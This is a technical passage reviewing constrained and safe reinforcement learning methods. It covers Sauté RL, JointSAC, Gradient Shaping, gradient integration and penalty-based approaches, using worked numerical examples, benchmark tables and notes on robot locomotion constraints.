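Suppose the risk limit is 85% and the current policy is to move right. A left move appears to be within the limit, at 82.4%, and earns more, so the algorithm switches to left. But the risk of always moving left is 88.6%, so the algorithm switches back to right. Moving left then appears safe again, and the cycle repeats forever.

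The 82.4% estimate is correct for a single left move followed by right moves. The mistake is using it for a policy that moves left every time the robot returns to that position. In this example, any limit between 82.4% and 88.6% causes the problem. Lee and colleagues warn that the flipping can look like ordinary noise under some training settings, especially when a neural network estimates the values.

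A policy that moved left 82% of the time would have a risk of exactly 85%, but a deterministic policy can't randomise. This mixture would also violate a UCMDP's limit, because that limit applies to each action and moving left would still have a risk of about 88%. Recovery RL might flip in a similar way, because its risk estimates also depend on the current policies.

In this example, applying the limit in every state also lowers the score. From the position beside the goal, always moving left has a risk of only 62% and scores −2.05, compared with −2.99 for moving right. A limit that applied only at the start of a run would allow this policy. But the robot may slip back to the position beside the pit, where the same policy breaks the limit, so it has to accept the lower score.

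### Remembering past failures

Lee and colleagues' first solution, recursive constraints, requires an action to pass every safety test so far, not just the latest one. Moving left passes the first test at 82.4% but fails the second at 88.6%, so the algorithm permanently excludes it.

This works if every estimate is accurate. But estimates are close to random early in training, so a safe action could fail the test once and be excluded permanently. A later version avoids this by testing actions over increasingly long horizons. It first calculates the chance of failure within one step, which doesn't depend on the policy, then within two steps, and so on. An action must pass at every horizon, so the set of permitted actions can only shrink, and with a finite number of states and actions it must eventually stop changing. The resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary, because an action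 that fails at a short horizon stays excluded even if later policies would make it safe.

The follow-up paper, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2023), defines a stable update rule and proves that it meets some of the requirements. The rule produces overly cautious policies, so the paper relaxes it with adaptive hysteresis.

Hysteresis means that a decision depends on what happened before. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that it does not keep switching at 19. A simple safety rule could likewise exclude an action when its estimated risk exceeds 85% and readmit it only below 80%. In the robot example, moving left would fail at 88.6%, and the later estimate of 82.4% would not be low enough to bring it back. (These thresholds are invented, and the published method adapts its hysteresis instead of using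 a fixed gap.)

*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* reports that adaptive hysteresis stays stable on this example and gives less cautious policies than the stable rule or recursive constraints. Its policies also respond more consistently when the limit changes, so a looser limit is more likely to permit more risk and earn more reward. But the researchers call the method heuristic, and their proofs concern the stable rule. They report that adaptive hysteresis can work with function approximation, including neural networks.

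Both papers use one reward and one probability limit. An engineer could put collisions and lane departures in the same set of forbidden states, but the limit would then apply to the chance of either. Neither method could allow a 5% chance of leaving the lane but only a 1% chance of a collision.

### A budget that the policy can see

Sauté RL applies a budget to the total cost of each run. To stay within it, a policy needs to know how much it has already used. A car with 3 seconds left in its budget can swing around a lorry, but a car that used its 3 seconds on an earlier lorry has to wait. An ordinary policy can't distinguish the two cars if they have the same position, speed and surroundings.

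Sauté RL adds the remaining share of the budget, $z$, to the state. It starts at 1 and changes after each step:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C(s_t,a_t)/d}{\gamma_C},$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\gamma_C$ is the discount factor for the cost. Without discounting, a car with a 3-second budget has $z=2/3$ after one second over the line and $z=0$ after three. With discounting, the division by $\gamma_C$ increases the remaining share at each step, because later costs count for less.

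The task reward stays the same while $z$ is zero or more, and a large penalty replaces it once $z$ becomes negative. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the enlarged state without a Lagrange multiplier.

In theory the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, so if some policy can stay within the budget, the best policy never takes even a small chance of exceeding it. In practice the penalty has to be finite, which brings back part of the difficulty with fixed penalties. Following the queue is worth 1 unit more than swinging out but has a 12.5% chance of exceeding the budget, so a single penalty has to be more than 8 units to make swinging out the better choice. If the chance were one in a million, the penalty would have to be more than a million units, and the policy would need a great deal of training to learn about such a rare event.

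The method extends naturally to several constraints by adding a remaining budget for each to the state and applying the penalty when any budget runs out. Because the budgets are separate, the policy can't offset collisions with unused lane time. But it has to learn what to do at every combination of remaining budgets. Three budgets with ten levels each give 1,000 combinations for every original state, many of which will be rare in training.

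A budget suits costs that accumulate, such as time spent over a line or wear on a motor, but it is less suitable for collisions. If one collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is below 1, the policy must guarantee that it avoids every collision. No policy can do this on a real road, so the problem has no solution. A budget of 1 or more would allow a collision on every trip.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) groups the method with those that limit expected cost. Wachi and colleagues instead list it under limits that hold with probability 1, which fits its construction better. They say its safety guarantee applies only after convergence, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues agree in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it may break the limit while learning. The guarantee does not carry over to a trained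 neural network, because the network only approximates the optimal policy.

In the lorry example, the budget reduces the reward from 9 to 7. The reduction could be larger or smaller in a real task, depending on how much reward the policy can gain from occasional long breaches.

### Capping the value of unsafe actions

Rao and colleagues require the policy to avoid failure at every step, even when an adversary disturbs the system. Their method replaces the cost with a safety margin $g(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. For a car, the margin might be its distance from the nearest obstacle minus half a metre.

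A safety critic learns roughly how small this margin will become if the policy continues. If an action leads to a state 2 metres inside the safe region and later to one 0.3 metres inside it, the second state determines the action's safety value. Leaving out the adversary for simplicity, the update for this value is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)g(s)+\gamma\min\{g(s),\;\mathbb E[V_{\text{safe}}(s')]\},$$

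where $V_{\text{safe}}(s')$ is the safety value of the next state under the current policy. A second critic then combines reward and safety:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{R(s,a),g(s)\}+\gamma\min\{R(s,a)+\mathbb E[V(s')],\;Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\}.$$

Here $V(s')$ is the highest combined value available in the next state. This update is a Bellman operator, meaning that it computes a value from the values of the next states. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the first term is small, and the value of an action is roughly the smaller of its future reward and its safety value. The policy chooses the action with the highest combined value.

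Suppose overtaking a cyclist has a reward value of 10 and a safety value of −0.5, while waiting has a reward value of 8 and a safety value of 2. Multiplying the safety margin by 10 makes the safety values −5 and 20. Overtaking then scores −5 and waiting scores 8, so the car waits. Raising the reward value of overtaking to 1,000 would not change its score, whereas under Objective Suppression a large enough reward can still outweigh the danger.

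The multiplication matters because the cap can also affect safe actions. Without it, waiting would score only 2. A third action with a reward value of 5 and a safety value of 3 would score higher, although waiting is safe and earns more. The scale factor $K$ has to be large enough that the cap never reduces the value of a safe action. Rao and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

$$K\ge\frac{(2-\gamma)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

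where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies produce. With $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and a smallest value of 0.1, $K$ has to be at least 1,010. If the smallest value is 0.01, it has to be at least 10,100. Such large factors can make training numerically unstable, so Rao and colleagues recommend raising $K$ as far as is practical.

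### What the unified operator guarantees

The two critics depend on each other. The combined values determine the policy, the policy determines the safety values, and the safety values cap the combined values. A small change in the combined values can change the chosen action and suddenly alter its estimated safety, much as in the robot example. The algorithm therefore updates the safety critic faster than the combined critic, so the safety estimates can keep up with the policy.

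For finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, Rao and colleagues prove that if learning starts at or near values that correctly separate safe actions from unsafe ones, it keeps that separation and the policy stays safe. They also prove that, with a large enough $K$, the policy converges to the highest reward that any safe policy can earn. The proof does not show that learning will reach such values from an arbitrary start.

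The proof also assumes that the safety critic gives a clearly negative value to every action that could leave the safe region. This is hard to satisfy when outcomes are random, because the critic averages over them. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of leading to a safety value of 2 and a 1% chance of −1. The average is 1.97, so the action counts as safe. The assumption excludes such cases, even though a UCMDP is meant to control small random risks. The method handles the danger properly if the designer models it as the adversary's choice, because the critic then uses the value of the worst outcome instead of the average.

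The formulation has a single safety margin. A designer could combine several constraints by taking the smallest of their margins at each moment, which is positive only if every constraint holds. This would work for constraints that must never fail, but it would not let the designer set a different acceptable failure rate for each one.

The researchers built a neural-network version called JointSAC and tested it on 11 simulated tasks, three with standard walking or balancing robots and eight with robots that had a speed limit. In every task, an adversary tried to make the robot break its constraint or to stop it from making progress. The researchers trained each method five times and ran 300 test episodes per training run. The table gives the average reward on four of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

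| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit, v0 | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) |
| Walker2d with a speed limit, v1 | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) |

The safety filter is a separate controller that replaces an action only when the task policy is about to leave the safe region. JointSAC earned more reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks and nearly tied with it on the other. The filter may lose reward because the task policy keeps choosing actions that would cross the boundary, while JointSAC learns a route that avoids it.

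JointSAC had the highest reward of all five methods on six tasks. On four others, at least one Lagrangian method earned more reward but also had more violations. On Walker2d, for example, JointSAC earned 28% less than the Lagrangian version of PPO, which had an average cost of 0.25. The permitted cost was zero, so the extra reward may have come partly from behaviour the constraint was supposed to prevent.

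JointSAC's average cost was above zero on four tasks, so the guarantee did not hold once the method used neural networks, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Even if 1,500 independent episodes contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The method also needs a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, and both are hard to obtain on a real road.

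### Limits on each step can still be averages

State-wise constrained policy optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, shares an abbreviation with the SCPO mentioned earlier but is a different method. It adds the highest cost so far in a run to the state, and limits the expected value of that maximum at the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed this limit, using the fact that a small policy update changes the expected cost by only a limited amount. The method allows a separate limit for each constraint. Wachi and colleagues classify it as limiting the expected cost of each step, and list its safety guarantee as applying after convergence.

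Despite the name, this does not limit the risk in each state. When every cost is 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability of at least one breach during a run, so the car that takes the narrow-street shortcut would still meet a 1% limit, as it does in a CMDP. The proof also relies on accurate cost estimates, which a neural network can't guarantee.

The same distinction matters in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), which proves "zero constraint violation" throughout learning. Its algorithm handles several constraints, each with its own limit, and several objectives, such as speed and energy use. For each objective, it estimates the best value that any safe policy could achieve, then looks for a policy that balances the shortfalls from these values according to the user's preferences.

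To learn safely, the algorithm needs a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and it needs to know that policy's expected costs. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could fill this role in driving. The algorithm then takes these steps before each episode:

1. It proposes a new policy, using optimistic estimates of the rewards.
2. It calculates an upper bound on the expected cost of that policy.
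3. If the bound exceeds a limit, it chooses at random between the new policy and the known safe one, with a probability that brings the average cost bound back to the limit.

Suppose the limit on the collision rate is 5%, the safe policy's rate is 1% and the upper bound on the new policy's rate is 9%. The algorithm uses each policy with probability one half, because the average of 1% and 9% is 5%. With high probability, every mixture chosen this way meets the limit.

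But the random choice is made only once, at the start of the episode. In half of the episodes, the car follows the new policy throughout, with a collision risk that could be as high as 9%. "Zero violation" means that the expected cost, calculated before the random choice, stays within the limit. Collisions can still occur, and the risk can exceed 5% in some states. The paper's "stepwise" version limits the expected cost at a chosen time step, but that cost is also averaged over the states the car might be in.

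The algorithm's final policy meets the same limits. Its shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many episodes. Learning is considerably slower with a safe policy that is close to the limit, because halving its distance from the limit quadruples one term in the bound.

Li and colleagues also relax the assumptions about the safe policy. If its costs are unknown, the algorithm first runs the policy to measure them. With two stepwise constraints, a distance of 0.04 from each limit, a million planned episodes and a 5% allowance for error, the proof caps this measurement at about 94,000 episodes. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm may break the limits while searching for one, but the total violation has a bound that does not grow with further training.

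All these results require finite sets of states and actions, and none of the guarantees covers a neural network. The algorithm counts how often it has visited each combination, which is impossible when a car's speed and position vary continuously. The bound also grows quickly with the number of states, so guaranteeing the same reward with ten times as many states takes about 1,000 times as many episodes.

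Vignola and colleagues extend safe learning to continuous states, for a single limit on expected cost. Their algorithm samples a set of plausible models of how the robot moves and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to the truth, a policy that meets a slightly tighter limit in every model also meets the original limit on the real robot. The proof assumes an initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe for every motion this model allows. Under these and some further assumptions, the algorithm stays within the limit throughout learning with high probability and reaches nearly the best reward in a finite number of episodes.

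The proof can require an enormous number of models. If each state variable has a 50% chance of being close to the truth in any one model, getting a 95% chance of at least one good model takes about 3,100 models for 10 variables and 3.1 million for 20. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, and they tested the approach on physical robots. For larger problems, they use a small group of neural networks as the plausible models. The proof covers only Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, so the neural-network version has no formal guarantee.

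## Choosing among constraint updates: gradient shaping on benchmark robots

Most guarantees for several separate limits apply only to problems with finite sets of states. With a neural network, engineers usually give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier and add the weighted gradients. On a simulated car with three constraints, this approach produced policies that earned little reward and still broke their limits. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute such failures to redundant and conflicting constraints. Their method, Gradient Shaping, filters the constraints before each update.

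### Measuring redundancy and conflict

Let $v_i$ be the direction in which a small change of the policy's parameters lowers expected cost $i$ fastest. The cosine similarity of two constraints is

$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two constraints' gradients is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues call two constraints redundant if their similarity is at least a threshold $\beta$, conflicting if it is at most $-\sigma$, and independent if it is close to zero.

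They illustrate this with a car that must keep its lane, avoid collisions and hold a minimum speed. In their example, the lane and collision constraints are redundant, while the lane and minimum-speed constraints conflict.

Suppose the car's policy has only two parameters: how strongly it steers towards the middle of the lane, and its target speed. With invented numbers, the directions that lower each cost are:

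| Constraint | Change in steering | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 3 | −4 |
| Collision | 4 | −3 |
| Minimum speed | 0 | 5 |

Each direction has a length of 5, so the similarity of lane and collision is $(3\times4+4\times3)/25=0.96$. The similarity is −0.8 for lane and minimum speed and −0.6 for collision and minimum speed. With $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.7$, lane and collision are redundant, lane and minimum speed conflict, and collision and minimum speed are neither redundant nor in conflict.

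Adding the lane and collision directions gives (7, −7), which is almost twice as long as either, so the policy changes as if the danger had doubled. Adding the lane and minimum-speed directions gives (3, 1), whose length is only 3.2 because the two directions mostly cancel.

Yao and colleagues expect that, in principle, averaging all the gradients should still lead to the best policy when constraints are redundant or conflicting. During learning, however, redundant constraints can make the policy too cautious, and conflicting ones can trap it close to where it started.

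Objective Suppression also counts redundant constraints twice, because its suppression factor sums all the predicted costs. If two critics each predict a cost of 0.2 for the same danger, a suppression strength of 3 leaves 30% of the task reward, compared with 55% if only one critic covered that danger. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with any of the rules below.

The similarity describes the current policy and averages over everything the car does. Two constraints that agree on bends but conflict beside parked vans can therefore look independent over a whole trip.

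### Four ways to combine the gradients

Yao and colleagues compared four update rules. Each keeps the reward gradient and adds a safety term made from the constraint gradients after the multipliers have scaled them.

- Use all: add every constraint gradient at full strength.
- Random choice: pick one constraint at random and use its gradient at full strength.
- Most violated: use only the constraint whose cost is furthest above its limit.
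- Gradient Shaping: filter the constraints, then pick one at random from those that remain.

Random choice is a Lagrangian variant of *CRPO* (2020). It keeps the reward in every update and can pick a constraint that the policy already satisfies, whereas the original algorithm devotes whole steps to reducing one violated constraint. The results for random choice are therefore not a test of CRPO itself.

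As published, the most-violated rule compares the raw excess of each cost over its limit, so its choice depends on the units of each cost. A lane cost of 27 against a limit of 25 would take priority over a collision rate of 6% against a limit of 1%, even though the collision rate is six times its limit.

Gradient Shaping works as follows:

1. Shuffle the constraints and put the first into a candidate set.
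2. Go through the others in order. Add a constraint only if its similarity to every current candidate lies between $-\sigma$ and $\beta$.
3. Pick one candidate at random, with equal probabilities.
4. Multiply its gradient by the number of candidates divided by the total number of constraints.

In the example, if the lane constraint comes first, it excludes the other two, and its gradient is scaled by one-third. If collision or minimum speed comes first, both become candidates, and the gradient of the one picked is scaled by two-thirds. The table gives the resulting safety terms when all multipliers equal 1 and minimum speed is the most violated constraint.

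| Rule | Possible safety terms | Average over many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Use all | (7, −2) | (7, −2) |
| Random choice | (3, −4), (4, −3) or (0, 5) | (2.33, −0.67) |
| Most violated | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient Shaping | (1, −1.33), (2.67, −2) or (0, 3.33) | (1.22, 0) |

On average, random choice produces an update in the same direction as using all the gradients, but a third as large. Gradient Shaping's average update is smaller still, unless its filter excludes nothing, in which case the two rules are identical. With $N$ constraints and $m$ candidates, each candidate has a $1/m$ chance of selection and a strength of $m/N$, so its average weight is $1/N$, the same as under random choice. The excluded constraints get no weight on that step.

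The filter also does not use the multipliers. Suppose the car easily meets its minimum speed, so that constraint's multiplier is zero, but keeps leaving its lane. If the minimum-speed constraint comes first in the shuffle, it can still exclude the lane constraint. If the algorithm then picks minimum speed, the safety term is zero. The published algorithm does not check for this, although the lane multiplier would keep rising and strengthen later updates.

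Noise is another difficulty because the algorithm estimates each gradient from limited experience. If the noise in two estimates is independent and as large as the true gradients, the measured similarity is only about half the true value. Two identical constraints would then have a similarity of about 0.5 and could pass through the filter as if they were different.

### What the convergence bound promises

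Yao and colleagues give a bound on the average squared length of the shaped safety gradient over $T$ training steps:

$$\mathbb E\big[\|v_{\text{shaped}}\|^2\big]\le\frac{V_0-V^*}{T\alpha}+B^2\big(\mathbb E[N_R]+\mathbb E[N_C]\big)+\frac{\alpha B^2L}{2}.$$

$V_0-V^*$ is the gap between the initial cost and the lowest possible cost, $\alpha$ is the step size, $B$ is the greatest length of any constraint gradient, and $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradients change. $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that the filter removes at a step.

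Longer training shrinks the first term and a smaller step size shrinks the last, but neither shrinks the middle term. Leaving the multipliers aside, the shaped gradient is never longer than $B$, so its squared length is at most $B^2$ even without a theorem. If the filter removes one constraint per step on average, the middle term alone equals $B^2$, so the bound adds no information.

Even a tight bound would not show the policy is safe. A small gradient means small changes to the policy barely affect the cost, which can happen while the cost is still far above its limit. The bound also leaves out the reward. Yao and colleagues present the extra terms as an advantage, because noise may help the policy escape a poor solution, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

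### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used Circle tasks, in which a ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path, and Goal tasks, in which a simple point robot or a car has to reach a target. The original tasks had one cost each, so the researchers defined three binary costs: one for crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, one for going too fast, and one for going too slowly.

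The two-constraint tasks left out the minimum speed. Yao and colleagues expected the two remaining constraints to be redundant, since a fast robot is more likely to cross a boundary. They intended the minimum speed to create a conflict when added. They judged which constraints were redundant or conflicting from intuition about the tasks, not from measured similarities.

For the Circle tasks, the researchers added each rule to Lagrangian versions of four standard algorithms: PPO, SAC, TRPO and DDPG. They trained each combination with five random seeds and averaged the results over 20 episodes. They summarised safety by dividing each cost by its limit and reporting the largest ratio, so a value of 1 or less means the policy met every limit. The table gives the average reward across the four algorithms, with this ratio in brackets.

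| Task | Gradient Shaping | Use all | Random choice | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, 2 constraints | 250 (1.10) | 238 (1.03) | 279 (2.21) | 251 (1.16) |
| Car-Circle, 2 constraints | 217 (1.11) | 142 (2.05) | 221 (1.76) | 157 (1.01) |
| Drone-Circle, 2 constraints | 367 (0.92) | 230 (0.84) | 425 (2.21) | 242 (0.84) |
| Ball-Circle, 3 constraints | 293 (0.77) | 164 (1.68) | 696 (2.92) | 99 (1.81) |
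| Car-Circle, 3 constraints | 197 (0.72) | 22 (2.94) | 213 (1.44) | 5 (2.73) |
| Drone-Circle, 3 constraints | 551 (1.01) | 312 (1.75) | 633 (3.06) | 314 (1.70) |

Five of these averages differ from the published ones, which do not match the individual results behind them. The largest correction is to the reward for random choice on Ball-Circle with three constraints, which was printed as 504 instead of 696. The rewards for Gradient Shaping and for using all the gradients on Car-Goal with three constraints also look like a copying error, because they differ only in sign (2.22 ± 5.20 and −2.22 ± 5.20).

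Gradient Shaping's advantage is clearest with three constraints. On Car-Circle, using all the gradients gave little reward and almost three times the permitted cost. A car that barely moves would explain both, since it makes little progress around the circle and keeps falling below the minimum speed. This fits the researchers' account of policies that get stuck near their starting point.

Random choice earned more reward than Gradient Shaping on all six Circle tasks, but its average cost was always well above the limit. On the three-constraint tasks, Gradient Shaping earned 7% less with the car, 13% less with the drone and 58% less with the ball. Some of the extra reward under random choice may come from breaking the speed limit, so these differences show roughly how much reward is lost by complying with the constraints on each task.

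Gradient Shaping often exceeded the limit slightly. Its average cost was 10% over on Ball-Circle with two constraints, 11% over on Car-Circle with two, and 1% over on Drone-Circle with three. On the Goal tasks, where the researchers used only PPO, it was 11% over on Car-Goal with two constraints and 4% over on Point-Goal with three. It met every limit in 15 of the 28 combinations of task and algorithm, and was no more than 10% over in another 9. Using all the gradients met every limit in 8 combinations, the most-violated rule in 6, and random choice in 3.

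Some results can also be unsafe when the average cost is below 1. On Car-Circle with three constraints, the TRPO version of Gradient Shaping had an average cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Results that all fell between 0 and 1 could not vary that much, so at least one must have exceeded the limit. The SAC version had an average cost of 1.18, which is above the limit.

The overall ranking also has exceptions. On Car-Goal with two constraints, random choice earned slightly more reward than Gradient Shaping (31.35 against 30.57) and came closer to the limit (1.03 against 1.11). On Point-Goal with three constraints, using all the gradients met the limit, which Gradient Shaping did not, but earned less than half as much reward.

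It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the filter. With three constraints and the same multipliers, using all the gradients makes the average constraint update three times as large as choosing one gradient at random. A baseline that averages the gradients would show whether policies fail because the update is too large or because it involves every constraint at once. The published comparison lacks this baseline, and it does not test removing redundant constraints separately from removing conflicting ones.

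### Adding more constraints

Yao and colleagues also increased the number of constraints on Ball-Circle. Using all the gradients or only the most violated constraint had difficulty producing safe policies, and random choice produced rewarding but unsafe ones. Gradient Shaping performed consistently as the number of constraints grew.

The new constraints had similar speed thresholds and boundary positions to the existing ones. Adding similar constraints is a natural test for a method that removes redundant ones, but it doesn't show how the method would handle a dozen different requirements.

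Near-copies also change the balance between reward and safety. Suppose a policy has three independent constraints, and a designer adds three copies of each. The filter still leaves three candidates, but there are now 12 constraints in total, so each group's average weight falls from 1/3 to 1/12. The multipliers would have to be four times as large to keep the same pressure on the policy. Using all the gradients would instead quadruple the pressure.

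Adding constraints also increases computation, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The number of pairwise similarities needed per update rises from 3 with three constraints to 66 with 12.

### Starting outside the limits

Gradient Shaping drops one of two conflicting constraints for a step, even if the policy is violating both. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) look for an update that makes progress on both. Like other trust-region methods, theirs limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change at each step. The trust region is the set of policies within that limit. If a policy starts far from satisfying the constraints, the trust region may contain no policy that satisfies them all.

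One response is to pick a violated constraint and reduce its cost until the limits come within reach. Kim and colleagues instead use gradient integration, which finds the smallest change $x$ of the parameters that satisfies a condition for each constraint:

$$\min_x\;\tfrac12x^\top Hx\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_k\cdot x\ge c_k\quad\text{for all }k.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the policy's actions. For a violated constraint, $c_k$ is the reduction in cost needed to get slightly below the limit, or the largest reduction that the trust region allows for that constraint alone, whichever is smaller. For a constraint whose cost is comfortably below its limit, $c_k$ is negative, so the cost can rise a little. If the resulting parameter change is too large for the trust region, the algorithm shortens it.

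In this example, the two-parameter car from earlier is badly violating both its lane and minimum-speed constraints. The trust region allows a change of length 1, and $H$ is the identity matrix. A step chosen for the lane constraint alone is (0.6, −0.8), which lowers the lane cost by 5 but raises the speed cost by 4. A second step for speed alone lowers the speed cost by 5 but raises the lane cost by 4, so after two steps each cost has fallen by only 1.

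Gradient integration requires a reduction of 5 in both costs, and the smallest change that achieves this is (3, 1), which the algorithm shortens to about (0.95, 0.32). Each step lowers both costs by 1.6, so two steps lower them by 3.2. Adding the two gradients would give the same direction here because they are equally long. But if the lane multiplier were 3, the sum would be (9, −7), which lowers the car's speed and makes the speed violation worse.

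The method progresses more slowly as the conflict worsens. At a similarity of −0.8, each cost falls 32% as much as it would with a step for that constraint alone. At −0.98, it falls 10% as much. If the directions are exactly opposite, no small change reduces both costs.

Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration brings a policy within every limit in a finite number of steps. The proof requires a sufficiently small trust region and a policy that meets every limit with room to spare. It also assumes that each cost is a convex function of the policy's parameters, so that gradient descent cannot end in a poor local minimum. This assumption generally does not hold for neural networks. They suggest that their method should have a better worst-case time than fixing one constraint at a time, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

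The full method was tested on three simulated walking robots, one biped and two quadrupeds. Each robot had to keep its body level, keep its centre of mass high enough, and put its feet down at the right times. On average, the method met all three constraints in about half as many training steps as the next best method, and it earned the highest reward on every robot. A separate test replaced only gradient integration with a rule that handled the constraints in order. The policy then took longer to meet the constraints and its training was less stable, so gradient integration accounts for at least part of the improvement.

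The full method can also apply the limit to the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is more cautious. Kim and colleagues used a multiple of about 1.27 in some tests with a single constraint, and this led to 44% fewer violations than the next best method. With that multiple, a policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 would score 32.7 and fail a limit of 25. This approach penalises variation between runs but still doesn't impose a limit in every state, and the walking tests limited only the mean.

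The computation for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of constraints, but the algorithm integrates gradients only when it can't find a policy within the limits. Yao and colleagues object that the method is tied to trust-region algorithms and hard to use with other algorithms.

### Newer ways to combine constraints

Several later methods avoid the matrix $H$ and use only gradients, which makes them easier to combine with common algorithms. *CSPO* computes a separate correction for each violated constraint and makes it smaller where the cost changes steeply, so the policy is less likely to overshoot. It sums these corrections, so conflicting ones can still partly cancel.

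First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO), published in August 2025, splits the problem into smaller ones and moves the policy to a nearby one that meets each constraint. It measures the distance between policies by the difference in their action probabilities. The announcement, Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026), claims higher rewards than existing algorithms while respecting several limits, but gives no figures. A method of this kind must handle corrections that undo one another. In the car example, moving to the nearest point that satisfies the lane constraint lowers the speed, and correcting the speed breaks the lane constraint again.

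None of the four rules that Yao and colleagues compared checks whether the safety term conflicts with the reward. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) addresses such conflicts with updates that raise the reward and lower a combined measure of risk at the same time. Its proof assumes exact gradients, but a robot has to estimate them from experience.

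### A penalty that starts at the limit

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to fixed penalties, but penalise only the excess over each limit:

$$J_R(\pi)-w\sum_i\max\big(0,\;J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

This removes the main weakness of an ordinary fixed penalty. In the earlier example, driving fast earns 10 per trip with a 3% collision rate, and driving slowly earns 7 with no collisions. No ordinary penalty could single out the best mixture under a 1% limit. With the new penalty, the car can drive fast on up to a third of trips without being penalized. Beyond that, each extra percentage point of fast trips earns 0.03 units but, with $w=150$, adds a penalty of 0.045. The best plan is therefore to drive fast on exactly a third of trips, and this holds for any weight above 100.

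Sun and colleagues prove the general result that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original if the weight is at least as large as the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier. They combine the penalty with a trust region and split each update into three simpler steps, which adjust the policy, the slack in each constraint and a set of multipliers. Unlike an ordinary trust-region method, theirs always produces a solvable problem, even if the policy starts outside its limits.

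An idealised version of the method also provably never increases the total excess over the limits, but this does not protect each limit separately. If a policy goes from 3 units over its lane limit to 1 unit over both its lane and collision limits, the total falls from 3 to 2, but the policy now breaks the collision limit, which it previously met. The practical version uses approximations based on PPO, and its bound on violations is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a trust-region size of 0.01, the bound allows a cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state.

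The experiments covered eight simulated tasks. Although the theory allows any number of constraints, the results list only one cost per task, with a limit of 25, so they do not show how the method handles redundant or conflicting constraints. In the final evaluation, the method earned the highest average reward on all eight tasks and met the limit on six. It exceeded the limit on both Goal tasks, with average costs of 29.80 for the point robot and 31.36 for the car. On the car Goal task, a PID Lagrangian method met the limit at 24.62 but earned about half as much reward. The comparison on the CarCircle task is less reliable because two baselines have identical figures for both reward and cost.

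Sun and colleagues also varied the penalty weight from 5 to 40. Rewards barely changed on most tasks, as the theory predicts for large enough weights. On CarGoal, the average cost stayed between 29.3 and 29.9, so a larger penalty did not fix the violations. These may come from errors in estimating the cost or from the approximations in the practical algorithm.

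## Legged robots trained with many physical limits

Most of the simulated tasks above had between one and three constraints. A walking robot has many more, because every motor has limits on its angle, speed and torque (twisting force), and only the feet should touch the ground. Engineers usually turn these limits into penalties in the reward and adjust the weights by hand. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, say this tuning often takes several months. They replaced most of the penalties with eleven constraints, then trained seven simulated robots and tested two physical ones. (The lead author, Yunho Kim of the Korean university KAIST, did not work on the gradient-integration paper by Kim, Lee and Oh.)

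### Six probabilities and five averages

Six of the constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint exceeding its torque limit. The other five limit the average of a physical quantity. An average limit suits foot slip, for example, because a foot will sometimes slide on slippery ground whatever the robot does. The table gives the limits for Raibo, a four-legged robot built at KAIST, and the values measured after training in simulation and on outdoor walks.

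| Constraint | Type | Limit | Simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | Probability | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed out of range | Probability | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque out of range | Probability | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Contact with anything but the feet | Probability | 0.025 | 0.002 | – |
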